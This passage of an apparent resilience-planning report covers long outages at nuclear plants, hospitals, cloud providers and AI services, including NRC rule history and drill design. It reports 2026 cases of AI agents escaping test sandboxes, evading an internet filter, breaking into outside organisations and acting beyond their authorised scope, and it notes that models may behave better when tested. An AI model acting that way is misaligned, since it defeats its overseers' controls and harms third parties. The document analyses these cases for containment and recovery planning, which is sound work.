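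A fixed limit is easier to inspect, but staff may start to treat it as the length of the outage. A plan divided into phases avoids that mistake, and its weak points are the handovers between phases. Suppose the installed equipment lasts eight hours and a crew needs five to connect a portable pump, which leaves a margin of three hours. If debris blocks the road from the store and the job takes nine hours, the core loses cooling, even if the site has weeks of fuel for the pump.

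Staff can widen that margin by making the batteries last longer. Load shedding means switching off everything that the plant can do without, such as most of the lighting and duplicate gauges, and keeping power for the remaining instruments, the relief valves and the controls of the steam-driven pump. Suppose a battery holds 2,000 ampere-hours and the normal load is 400 amperes, so it would last five hours. If staff cut the load to 150 amperes after one hour, the remaining 1,600 ampere-hours last another 10.7 hours, for a total of 11.7. If they wait until the third hour has passed, the total is only 8.3. (Real batteries usually do a little better at low currents and worse in the cold.)

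The list of switches to turn off has to be written before an outage, because someone working it out from drawings by flashlight will lose hours of battery life and may switch off the wrong thing. Load shedding helped the batteries at Fukushima's Unit 3 last about a day and a half.

### Zaporizhzhia

The Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian forces have held since March 2022, has twice had to rely on diesel generators for weeks. On 23 September 2025 it lost its last 750-kilovolt power line. Its 330-kilovolt backup line had been out since May. According to NucNet's *IAEA confirms backup onsite power sufficient for 20 days*, staff had recently refilled the generators' tanks. The plant's previous loss of grid power, in July, had lasted less than four hours.

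The emergency generators worked, so the plant avoided a station blackout, but its only other backup was some mobile generators. NucNet reported that eight of the plant's 20 emergency generators were supplying 20 to 22 MW and the other 12 were on standby. United24 Media's *IAEA Urges Swift Power Restoration* later listed nine on standby and three in maintenance. Staff could rotate the generators this way only because the plant needed fewer than half of them. If it had needed all 20, stopping one for an oil change would have meant switching off important equipment.

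The plant continued to report fuel for more than ten days, because deliveries were replacing what the generators burned. Its coping time was not a fixed number but

days left = fuel in stock ÷ (daily use − daily deliveries)

A site can hold out indefinitely as long as deliveries match use, which is the aim of FLEX's last phase. When deliveries stop, it can hold out only until what is in its tanks runs out.

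Arranging safe access to the damaged lines took longer than repairing them. In IAEA's *Update 318* (2025), issued ten days into the outage, Director General Rafael Grossi said that Russia and Ukraine were both ready to make repairs on their own side of the front, but that technicians could not work there without risking their lives. Arranging a local ceasefire took weeks of negotiation, according to World Nuclear News' *External power restored to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant after 30 days*, while the repairs took days. An estimate of the outage's length based only on repair time would have been too short by most of a month.

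The second long outage began on 20 August 2026, when fighting cut the 330-kilovolt line, by then the only one in use. On 28 August the plant reported having about ten days of fuel, the regulatory minimum according to Nuclear Engineering International. The off-site depot had received its last delivery in March, and fighting had delayed the one due in May. But IAEA staff watched the plant bring in several dozen tonnes from two other places nearby.

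The diesel transfer may have gained the plant only about a day. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026) gives the plant's consumption just after the outage as 11 MW, and a large diesel generator burns very roughly 0.22 kilograms of fuel per kilowatt-hour. If the load during the outage was similar, the plant was using almost 60 tonnes a day.

According to UNN's *After prolonged blackout* (2026), the IAEA warned on 5 September that the plant could lose all power within a few days. The seventh ceasefire the agency had arranged took effect the same day. After workers cleared mines from the area, technicians repaired the line, and grid power returned on 7 September.

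According to *Power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant under pressure* (2026), by the Dutch nuclear regulator ANVS, there would be several weeks after the diesel ran out before the fuel could be damaged. The plant's reactors have not generated electricity since 2022. By the rough calculation above, a core that has been shut down that long boils away less than half a tonne of water an hour, and only once the water has heated up. UN News (2025) reports the IAEA's view that the fuel could eventually melt in a complete blackout. Both can be true, since the delay helps only if someone can bring in diesel or repair the power line in that time.

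Zaporizhzhia is therefore good evidence about fuel, maintenance and access to repairs over a long outage, but it is weak evidence on whether a plant could survive one that began at full power. On 8 November 2026 the plant lost all grid power again, for the 27th time in the war by the IAEA's count, according to Kyiv Independent's *Power to Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant cut, restored, IAEA says*. Power returned within about ten hours.

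### Four months on paper in Ireland

Patients keep arriving at hospitals during an outage. On 14 May 2021, criminals used Conti ransomware to encrypt a large part of the network of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health care. The HSE switched off all its computer systems, including healthy ones, to stop the attack from spreading. This was probably the right decision, but it made a partial outage total.

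Hospitals lost access to patients' records, scans and laboratory results, and many staff lost email and networked phones. Staff wrote everything down and carried results between departments by hand. Hospitals cancelled many outpatient appointments, and some cancer patients had their radiotherapy interrupted.

The accountancy firm PwC, which reviewed the attack for the HSE, found that the organisation had not planned for losing so much at once. Staff had to work out during the emergency which applications mattered most and what each one depended on. The order for restoring applications is the load-shedding list reversed, with the most important first.

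The attackers handed over a decryption key free of charge after six days, but staff still had to decrypt each server, check it and reconnect it safely. About half the applications were working a month after the attack, and it took until 21 September to decrypt all the servers and restore 99 per cent of the applications. PwC thought the recovery could have taken considerably longer without the key.

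Staff then had to enter every handwritten result into the computers while also doing that day's work. Plans for manual working usually cover how to fill in the forms but seldom specify who will type them up.

### Calculating the backlog for an AI service

The same arithmetic used for diesel applies to the backlog when an AI service fails. In an example with invented numbers, a pharmacy chain receives 1,000 prescriptions an hour and uses an AI model to check them for dangerous doses and combinations. If the model fails, the chain's pharmacists can check 150 an hour by hand, and 4,000 prescriptions can wait before patients begin to miss important doses.

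The queue grows by 1,000 − 150, or 850 prescriptions an hour, so the coping time is 4,000 ÷ 850, or 4.7 hours. Suppose half the prescriptions are repeats for patients who still have tablets at home. If staff put those aside, the urgent queue grows by 500 − 150, or 350 an hour, and the coping time rises to 11.4 hours.

That is the cheapest improvement because it needs no extra staff, but it is not enough for a full day. To stay below 4,000 for 24 hours, the urgent queue could grow by only 167 an hour, so the chain would have to put aside about 68 per cent of prescriptions. If only half can safely wait, the chain needs more pharmacists or a second model.

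If the outage lasts 24 hours and staff defer nothing, 20,400 prescriptions (850 × 24) are waiting when the model returns. If the repaired model can check 1,200 an hour and new prescriptions arrive at 1,000 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 200 an hour. It takes 102 hours to clear, which is about five days after the outage began.

Deferral changes who waits, but it does not change that total. With half the prescriptions put aside, the chain still has 20,400 waiting after a day, made up of 8,400 urgent ones and 12,000 repeats. If staff give the model all the urgent prescriptions first, the urgent queue shrinks by 700 an hour and clears in 12 hours. The repeats take the remaining 90 hours, so those patients need five days' tablets at home.

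| Change | Backlog after 24 hours | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,400 | 102 hours |
| Twice as many pharmacists during the outage | 16,800 | 84 hours |
| Pharmacists keep checking 150 an hour after the restart | 20,400 | 58 hours |
| The model can check 1,400 an hour instead of 1,200 | 20,400 | 51 hours |

Spare capacity after the restart helps more than extra people during the outage. A model that is 17 per cent faster halves the recovery time, because the chain normally runs close to its limit and new work takes up most of the model's capacity, leaving little for the backlog. A company that has cut its computing budget to match average demand will therefore recover slowly.

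The calculation is too optimistic in some ways. Pharmacists who check 150 prescriptions an hour on the first day will not keep that up for a week. People who hear nothing tend to send the same request twice, which lengthens the queue. The limit of 4,000 is also an average, and somebody could die within an hour if their urgent prescription is at the back of the queue. Staff should sort new prescriptions by urgency from the start, even if that slows the checking.

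Clearing the backlog afterwards also becomes impractical when an outage is long. The suspension of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, lasted roughly 18 days in 2026. A chain that depended on a single model and lost it for that long would build up 367,200 unchecked prescriptions, and clearing them at 200 an hour would take about 11 weeks. Changing the pharmacists' rota could not make up the difference. A service like this needs a fallback that can handle most of the normal load, or a plan for doing much less.

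FLEX's phases fit that plan reasonably well. The version below is an inference, not a published scheme.

| Phase | What the pharmacy chain uses | It has to last until |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | A simple rule-based check for known dangerous doses, and a queue that holds everything else | Pharmacists are at work with printed reference tables |
| On site | Pharmacists, and a smaller model on the chain's own computers | A second provider's model is running |
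| Outside | The second provider, plus pharmacists borrowed under contract | The main model is back and the backlog is gone |

The chain should measure how long each handover takes, as with the portable pump. If switching to the second provider takes two days because nobody has signed the data-protection agreement, the middle phase has to last two days. The chain should also repeat the calculation when its business grows, as the NRC expects of plants. At 1,500 prescriptions an hour, the coping time without deferral falls from 4.7 hours to 3.

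### Restarting in the right order

On 28 April 2025, at about half past twelve, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. The grid operators then had to restore power, but most power stations need electricity to start. Their pumps, fans and controls normally draw it from the grid.

A few power stations can start without electricity from the grid, which is called a black start. These are usually hydroelectric stations, which need little more power than it takes to open a gate and let the water through. Operators use such a station to energise a nearby line, connect some customers so that the generator has a steady load, and then start the next station. This creates a small working section of the grid, called an island. Operators join islands only when their frequencies match, because a bad connection can shut both down.

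Spain also drew power from France and Morocco, starting within about half an hour. Portugal could not do the same at first, because its only neighbour, Spain, had also lost power. Portugal's two black-start stations needed several attempts and were not running properly until late afternoon. Its transmission grid was fully restored soon after midnight, and Spain's at around four in the morning. Help from a working neighbour made a large difference, as it had at Fukushima, where Unit 6 helped Unit 5.

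Restarting a digital service requires a list of what each system needs in order to start, so that operators can begin with the systems that depend on no others. The usual problem is a circular dependency. For example, the login service may keep its settings in a database that only accepts users who have logged in through that service. Nobody notices this in normal operation because both are always running. Staff have to set up a way around each circular dependency before an outage, such as a local database password kept in a sealed envelope.

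An AI operator could restart in roughly this order, which is again an inference:

1. The network, the out-of-band access and the means of stopping everything again.
2. Logins, with new credentials if anyone or anything may have copied the old ones.
3. Logs and monitors, which staff check with a harmless test event.
4. Databases and other shared services.
5. The models, with a small share of the normal work and no ability to change other systems.
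6. Agents that can act on their own, a few at a time.

Restarting the agents before the monitors leaves the agents unmonitored when the rest of the system is least predictable. Operators face commercial pressure to do it anyway, because customers pay for the models and not for the monitors.

### Surges after the repair

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, spent most of its 20 October 2025 outage restarting systems. The outage began late the previous evening, Pacific time, in northern Virginia, AWS's oldest and busiest region. Two automatic programs were updating the address records of a database service called DynamoDB. One was running late and replaced a newer record with an outdated one, which the other then deleted because it was outdated. The database still worked, but other systems could not look up its address.

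Engineers restored the address in about two and a half hours. The region did not fully recover for another eleven.

The main reason was the service that rents out virtual machines. It keeps track of its physical servers by renewing a short-term lease with each one, and it records the leases in DynamoDB. The leases expired during the failure. When the database recovered, the service tried to renew so many at once that many renewals timed out before finishing and went back into the queue, so it made almost no progress. According to AWS's account, there was no established recovery procedure for this, so the engineers improvised, first limiting the incoming work and then restarting some of the machines that handled the leases.

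A second surge followed. New virtual machines started before their network settings had reached them, so automatic health checks marked healthy machines as faulty and removed them. Engineers had to switch off part of that automation as well.

The pharmacy chain could have the same problem. Its repaired model handles 1,200 prescriptions an hour, or 20 a minute. If the shops' software gives up on a request after ten minutes and sends it again, the model can answer only the first 200 in time. With 20,400 waiting, nearly all the requests it processes may be ones the shops have already abandoned.

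Software engineers know the remedies well. Staff let work in at a controlled rate, discard requests that nobody is waiting for any more, and have the shops wait for longer, slightly random periods before trying again, so they do not all call in the same second. The controls have to be in place before the restart, because there is no time to write them afterwards. They are more important with AI agents, because an agent with a task to finish may retry hundreds of times or look for another way in.

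### Knowing that the cause has gone

Operators sometimes have to restart a system before they know why it failed. Spain and Portugal had power again within 16 hours, but investigators needed months to establish how a rise in voltage had spread from one power station to the next. Waiting for their findings would have left 60 million people without power. After the restart, the Spanish operator ran the grid more cautiously, with more conventional power stations connected to help control the voltage. This cost money, but it was a sensible precaution while the diagnosis was incomplete.

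AWS knew its cause within hours. It still switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could correct it, not just in Virginia.

If waiting would hurt patients, the Spanish approach of restarting early with restrictions seems right for a hospital's scan-sorting model. It doesn't seem right for a test of hacking skills, since almost nobody suffers if the test runs a month later. OpenAI's quick return to cyber testing on 7 July 2026 had the risks of an early restart and little of the benefit.

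An operator can calculate how strongly a quiet period suggests that a repair worked. Suppose agents escaped from a test environment in 1 run in 100 before the repair. If staff then see 100 runs without an escape, the repair may have done nothing, because there was a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of 100 clean runs without it. They need 299 clean runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. If the original rate was 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000.

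Even that only works if the runs are independent and resemble the ones that went wrong. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, and an agent may have learned a new route that the test does not include. Staff therefore still need an explanation of what happened, which the runs can only supplement. Staff should also do the runs somewhere with no physical connection to the internet, since they are testing for an escape.

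### The pauses of 2026

AI developers stopped work several times in 2026, mostly for a few weeks and mostly one kind of work at a time. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models meant for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After its own models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

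Stopping only the risky work resembles load shedding. It disrupts less than stopping everything, so managers are more likely to agree to it early, but they must know which work is risky.

On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI's largest run had restarted, an agent in a training run, which may not have been the same one, got past the company's internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run, then announced a much wider pause covering training, testing and any use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

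Restarting "when we are confident" is better than restarting on a set date, because the date may arrive before the problem is fixed. But outsiders can't check that confidence, and the people who must judge it are losing money every day the pause continues. The August restart presumably also followed such a judgement. The one advantage of a set date is that customers can plan around it.

A pause in training hardly affects a pharmacy that already uses the finished model. A suspension such as Fable 5's removes the model, so the people who depend on it need to know whether to expect an outage of two days or two months. The developer often won't know, but it could still tell them what it is waiting for and update its estimate every day, as Daini's staff did with the pressure limits on their whiteboard.

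OpenAI could have set three checkable conditions for ending the September pause: engineers could explain how the agent got past the filter, they had closed that route in every training environment, and an agreed number of runs on an isolated network had produced no further attempts. Someone outside the training team would confirm that each condition was met. OpenAI would have to keep the details of the filter secret, but it could publish the conditions and who had signed them off.

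## Testing procedures and making them binding

An emergency procedure can go out of date without anyone noticing, because staff rarely use it. The engineer who knew the password leaves, a supplier changes its phone number, or someone moves the portable pump. The severe accident management guidelines (SAMG) at US nuclear plants are a well-documented case. The industry wrote them in the 1980s and 1990s, and the NRC encouraged but did not require plants to adopt them.

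### The 2011 inspection

On 29 April 2011, seven weeks after the tsunami struck Fukushima, the NRC told its inspectors to find out how each US plant had implemented the guidelines. The NRC's task force, Miller and colleagues, had asked for the inspection because they were considering whether to make the guidelines compulsory. Some task force members joined the inspectors at two of the plants.

The inspectors found that plants had implemented the guidelines inconsistently, and blamed this on the guidelines being voluntary. Only some plants gave staff extensive classroom and simulator training and tested them on it. According to figures the NRC released that June, every plant had the guidelines, but only about six in ten practised them in drills and about four in ten reviewed them regularly.

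The voluntary status probably mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the extensive damage mitigation guidelines (EDMG) were compulsory and also played little part in operators' training. The emergency operating procedures (EOPs) played a larger part, and operators had to pass examinations on them. Making a document compulsory may do little unless somebody also checks that people can use it.

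### From recommendations to a rule

Miller and colleagues described the existing requirements as a "patchwork" and made twelve recommendations, four of which dealt directly with long or combined failures. The table tracks these four recommendations through to the final rule.

| Recommendation, 2011 | Action in 2012 | Proposed rule, 2015 | Final rule, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: Strengthen plants' ability to cope with a station blackout | Order to every plant | Included, with equipment protected against newly calculated floods and earthquakes | Kept, but with protection only against the hazards in the original design |
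| 8: Combine EOPs, SAMG and EDMG, with clear command and realistic training | Request for public comment on a possible rule | Integrated response, training and drills, with SAMG still voluntary | Training kept, the rest removed |
| 9: Make emergency plans cover long blackouts and several units | Partly in the order, plus questions to plants about staffing and communications | Staffing and communications | Staffing removed, but the order's strategies for every unit kept |
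| 10: Study command and decision-makers' qualifications in such emergencies | Partly in the order | Command as part of integrated response | Removed with integrated response |

On 12 March 2012, only eight months after the task force reported, the NRC ordered every plant to prepare to cope indefinitely without its installed AC power. Turning the order into a general regulation took seven more years. NRC staff merged several overlapping rules into one, published the proposal in November 2015 and received 20 sets of comments (NRC, 2019).

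The proposal did not require plants to have severe accident management guidelines (SAMG). The NRC's commissioners had removed that requirement earlier in 2015 because they were not persuaded that the safety benefit justified adding it. Instead, plants promised in writing to keep their guidelines up to date, and NRC inspectors were to check on them periodically.

### The vote of January 2019

The commissioners approved the final rule, 10 CFR 50.155, by three votes to two on 24 January 2019. Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright formed the majority, and Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. The majority removed four requirements from the staff's draft:

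- **Reevaluated hazards.** After Fukushima, the NRC had asked plants to recalculate their possible floods and earthquakes using modern methods. Plants would have had to protect their emergency equipment against the new figures.
- **Integrated response.** Plants would have had to make their emergency documents work together under a defined command structure.
- **Staffing.** Plants would have needed enough people to carry out the strategies.
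- **Drills.** Plants would have had to demonstrate the strategies in drills or exercises, and repeat this in every eight-year period.

Plants must still have strategies for long blackouts and for large fires and explosions, with enough protected equipment and trained people to carry them out. They must also keep records of changes to the strategies and be able to read the water level in the spent fuel pools remotely. Separate emergency-planning rules still require drills, including practice with EDMG at least once every eight years.

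The majority relied mainly on the Backfit Rule, which limits the new requirements the NRC can impose on existing plants. A new requirement generally has to be necessary for adequate protection of the public or improve safety enough to justify its cost. The majority accepted that the 2012 orders met this standard but did not think the additions did. It preferred to address the new flood and earthquake figures plant by plant, since the hazards differ between sites and many plants had already adjusted their strategies. If a plant needed more protection, the NRC could still order it.

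The dissenters thought the majority had gutted the rule. Baran objected that plants would have to prepare only for hazards that engineers had mostly calculated decades earlier, when they knew much less about earthquakes and floods. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi had similarly relied on an outdated tsunami estimate. The dissenters also did not think voluntary work by the industry could replace a requirement, because a plant can stop work it has only volunteered to do.

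The NRC estimated that the final rule would cost only about $110,000 per site, or $7.2 million in all, because plants had already done nearly everything in it under the orders. This supports the majority's view that the orders had achieved most of what was needed. But it also means the rule added little, and the majority had removed the drills that would have shown whether the strategies still worked. The SAMG inspection therefore supports the dissenters on drills. The dispute over hazards is harder to judge, because a plant-by-plant review can work well if the regulator follows through on it.

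### The NRC's proposals of 2026

In July 2026 the NRC proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing that would sort accidents by how often they are likely to begin. The 553-page proposal covers many subjects, including emergency preparedness (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The NRC wants more adaptable ways to license new kinds of reactors, and would remove detailed requirements that it considers less important to safety at existing plants. It calls the new approach to emergency preparedness stronger and more risk-informed.

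That may be right for a small reactor that could not release much radioactivity. For existing plants, whether it is right depends on which details the NRC removes. A minimum number of staff or an interval between drills can easily look unimportant after twenty years without an emergency.

According to slides the NRC presented in August 2026, the proposal would also let designers assume, when analysing beyond-design-basis events, that all equipment works unless the event itself disables it. They would still have to examine the main uncertainties and any cliff-edge effects.

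This part of the proposal would leave 10 CFR 50.155 in place, but another part would let a plant propose a risk-based alternative to an acceptance criterion in any reactor licensing regulation if it could show the same level of safety. In principle, a plant might use this to change how it meets 10 CFR 50.155.

None of these changes is final. The NRC stopped taking comments on 31 August and expected to publish the final rule in December 2026. In September it made a second proposal, which would apply to existing plants as well as new ones. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists the second proposal's main provisions, including a change to how the NRC sets new requirements for existing plants, the issue that decided the 2019 vote.

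Reduced oversight could matter as much as changes to the rules. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) reports a staff recommendation that could cut direct inspection hours at US plants by 38 per cent. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule that would end the safety advisory committee's right to recommend new regulations and receive an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

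The NRC argues for narrowing the committee's work so that its experts can spend their time on new and important safety issues. That is reasonable, but the neglect of SAMG was not a new issue, and inspectors found it only by visiting the plants and asking.

### Designing a drill

Most drills are too short and too simple to test a plan for long or combined failures. A better drill would continue through a shift change, take away a tool that several teams share, start a second failure while staff are busy with the first, and end with a restart. The timetable below uses the pharmacy chain from the previous section and is inferred from the incidents in earlier sections.

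| Time | What the organisers do | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Stop the main model | Do pharmacists take over, and do they put urgent prescriptions first? |
| 11:00 | Switch off the company's chat system | Can staff reach each other another way? |
| 15:00 | Make the second provider's model approve some wrong doses | Does anyone notice, and which problem do they deal with first? |
| 18:00 | Send the first shift home | Does the new shift know what is switched off and why? |
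| 21:00 | Make the main model available again, with a full queue | Do staff check the monitors first and let work in gradually? |
| Midnight | End the drill | Has everything gone back to normal? |

The organisers should run the drill on copies of the systems, using old prescriptions, while other staff keep the real service going. They also need a code word for a real emergency, a person who can stop the drill, and a list of protections that nobody may switch off, because operators at Chernobyl disabled safety systems during a test.

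Testing takes a manageable amount of staff time. Under the rota's staffing formula, five hours with one failing system and nine hours with two require 162 hours of work, or about four working weeks for one person, not counting the organisers' and pharmacists' time.

Staff can know the date of a drill but should not know what will happen in it. Otherwise they may follow a script, as TEPCO's staff reportedly did before Fukushima. The drill should also include people outside the technical teams. In one of Google's disaster exercises, a data centre supposedly running on generators needed more diesel, but staff did not know how to get emergency spending approved. According to Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, one of them offered to put a six-figure bill on his own credit card.

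A developer that tests powerful agents also needs drills in which an engineer plays a misbehaving agent and tries another route each time the responders block one. These drills are less predictable and harder to compare with one another than drills that use a fixed list of faults, but a fixed list cannot show how a team copes with an AI system that works around the team's repairs.

### What to measure

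Observers should agree on the measures beforehand, because after a tiring day most people will remember that it went fairly well.

| Measure | How to take it | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fallback | Time from the first symptom until the fallback is handling the essential work | It is longer than the coping time |
| Decisions made without data | For each major decision, note which readings were missing and whether staff used a written default | Staff waited or guessed although a default existed |
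| Staff left in reserve | Count the qualified people without a task at the busiest moment | An essential task has nobody in reserve |
| Knowledge lost at handover | Ask the new shift ten questions that the old shift could answer | The new shift does not know about a disabled protection |
| Time to full recovery | Time from the repair until the backlog is gone | A surge stops the system again |

If the organisers have disabled the monitors, staff should be making decisions without data, so a large number of these decisions is not necessarily a bad sign.

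The worst drill result is more useful than the average. Suppose the pharmacy chain reaches its fallback after 2.5, 3.1 and 6 hours in three drills. The average is 3.9 hours, which is within its coping time of 4.7 hours, but in the 6-hour drill patients would have begun to miss important doses. Drills are better for finding faults than for showing that a plan is reliable, because even a plan that fails half the time has a one-in-eight chance of passing three drills in a row.

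How often to repeat a drill depends partly on how quickly staff leave. If a nuclear plant lost 5 per cent of its staff each year and an AI company lost 20 per cent, about two-thirds of the plant's drill participants would still be there after eight years, but only about one in six of the company's. These rates are invented, but they suggest an eight-year interval would be far too long for an AI company, whose systems also change much faster than a reactor. A full drill once a year seems sensible, with a shorter one after any change to the fallback, the login system or the monitors.

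### AI exercises and what they showed

Several AI exercises have been tabletop discussions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two in 2024. In the first, more than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours responding to an imagined attack on an AI system. The second had about 150 participants. The two exercises contributed to a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies should share information about such attacks.

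That was a useful subject, because in July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face spent days separately investigating the same attack. But a four-hour discussion cannot show whether a second shift could take over, and a playbook gives no times or error counts to compare with those from the next exercise.

RAND has run exercises in which people played senior US officials responding to cyberattacks that might have come from AI agents or a hostile country. The players' preferred responses depended heavily on who or what they thought was responsible, which they struggled to establish. Their difficulty supports the argument for procedures that start from what people can observe, although officials deciding national policy have more to consider than engineers who only need to stop a system.

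Real incidents have so far produced better measurements than these exercises. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI took ten days to find and stop one family of models. The company could test its new response plan by starting harmless runs in different parts of its systems, without telling the responders where, and timing how long the responders take to find and stop every run.

### What AI laws require

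Laws on AI incidents contain two kinds of duty that are easy to confuse. A duty to report requires a company to tell an authority that something has gone wrong, but a company can do this on time for every incident and still be unable to stop its own system. A duty to manage requires it to have the people, equipment and procedures to deal with the incident.

| Rule | Reporting | Managing |
|---|---|---|
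| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Staff who can respond to and recover from security breaches |
| California's SB 53 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A published framework that covers responding to critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | A published framework similar to California's |
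| White House accord | No fixed deadline | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Developers can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its reporting provisions cover long incidents fairly well, since developers should send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is over and a final report within 60 days after that. The code does not set a comparable standard for how long response teams should be able to keep working.

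California's SB 53 applies its main duties to large developers, who must publish their frameworks and follow them. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. This makes their commitments enforceable, but each developer decides what to commit to. A commitment only to "respond promptly" would be hard to enforce and would give staff little guidance during an overnight incident.

The reporting duty is also narrow. In California, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Another kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it might count only if the agents' behaviour met that last definition. The report would go to the state's emergency office, not to the victim, so Australia would not have learned of the breach of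 its Medicare portal through a similar duty alone.

Illinois' SB 315 introduces audits, which could catch the kind of neglect that the NRC found in 2011 because the auditor arrives after the developer has written the plan. But an audit will do so only if the auditor asks to see staff use the plan, since confirming that a fallback procedure exists shows very little about whether it works.

Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House accord in September 2026. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It may lead to useful audits, but the government can't enforce it in court, and a company under pressure could presumably withdraw.

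The California and New York laws deal mainly with developers, which leaves out organisations such as the pharmacy chain. Its customers need a working fallback even if the developer has filed a perfect report. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks to test their continuity plans at least once a year, including the switch from their main systems to their backups.

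### Binding rules or flexibility

The strongest evidence for binding rules is what happened to SAMG when nobody had to maintain them. AI companies also have a commercial reason to put off drills, because the people who would take part also build the products. And a failed response often harms someone outside the company. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI prepared for its agents to escape.

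Supporters of flexibility can also cite the NRC's response to Three Mile Island. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that some of its measures never went through a structured review, and the NRC later removed them after finding that they did not improve safety much. AI systems change faster than reactors, so a detailed rule could be obsolete before it takes effect. Companies might also spend their time documenting easy drills for an inspector instead of trying difficult ones and learning from the failures.

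A rule can specify the result and leave the method open. In 2011 the NRC's commissioners told staff to follow this principle, and the FLEX order broadly did. It required plants to maintain cooling but let them choose many of the details. A comparable rule for AI might require an organisation to show an independent observer, once a year, that it can move essential work to its fallback within its own coping time. During the test, the organisation would use its smallest permitted shift and do without one shared tool that the observer chooses. A developer of powerful agents would also have to find and stop every copy of a model within a fixed time.

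This is an inference, and no AI regulator has tried it. Organisations would be tempted to overstate their coping time, so the observer would have to check the calculation. Organisations could publish whether they passed and when they will fix the faults, but leave out details that would help an attacker. The duty should apply only to services whose failure could seriously hurt people, and to developers whose agents could harm outsiders, since a shop with a chatbot has little reason to hold a 14-hour drill.

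An expiry date would answer part of the case for flexibility. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* reports that the NRC intends to give all its future regulations a conditional expiry date of no more than five years. For long-lived reactors, a useful rule could lapse during a quiet period. An expiry date suits AI better, provided regulators must review the drill results before letting a requirement lapse.
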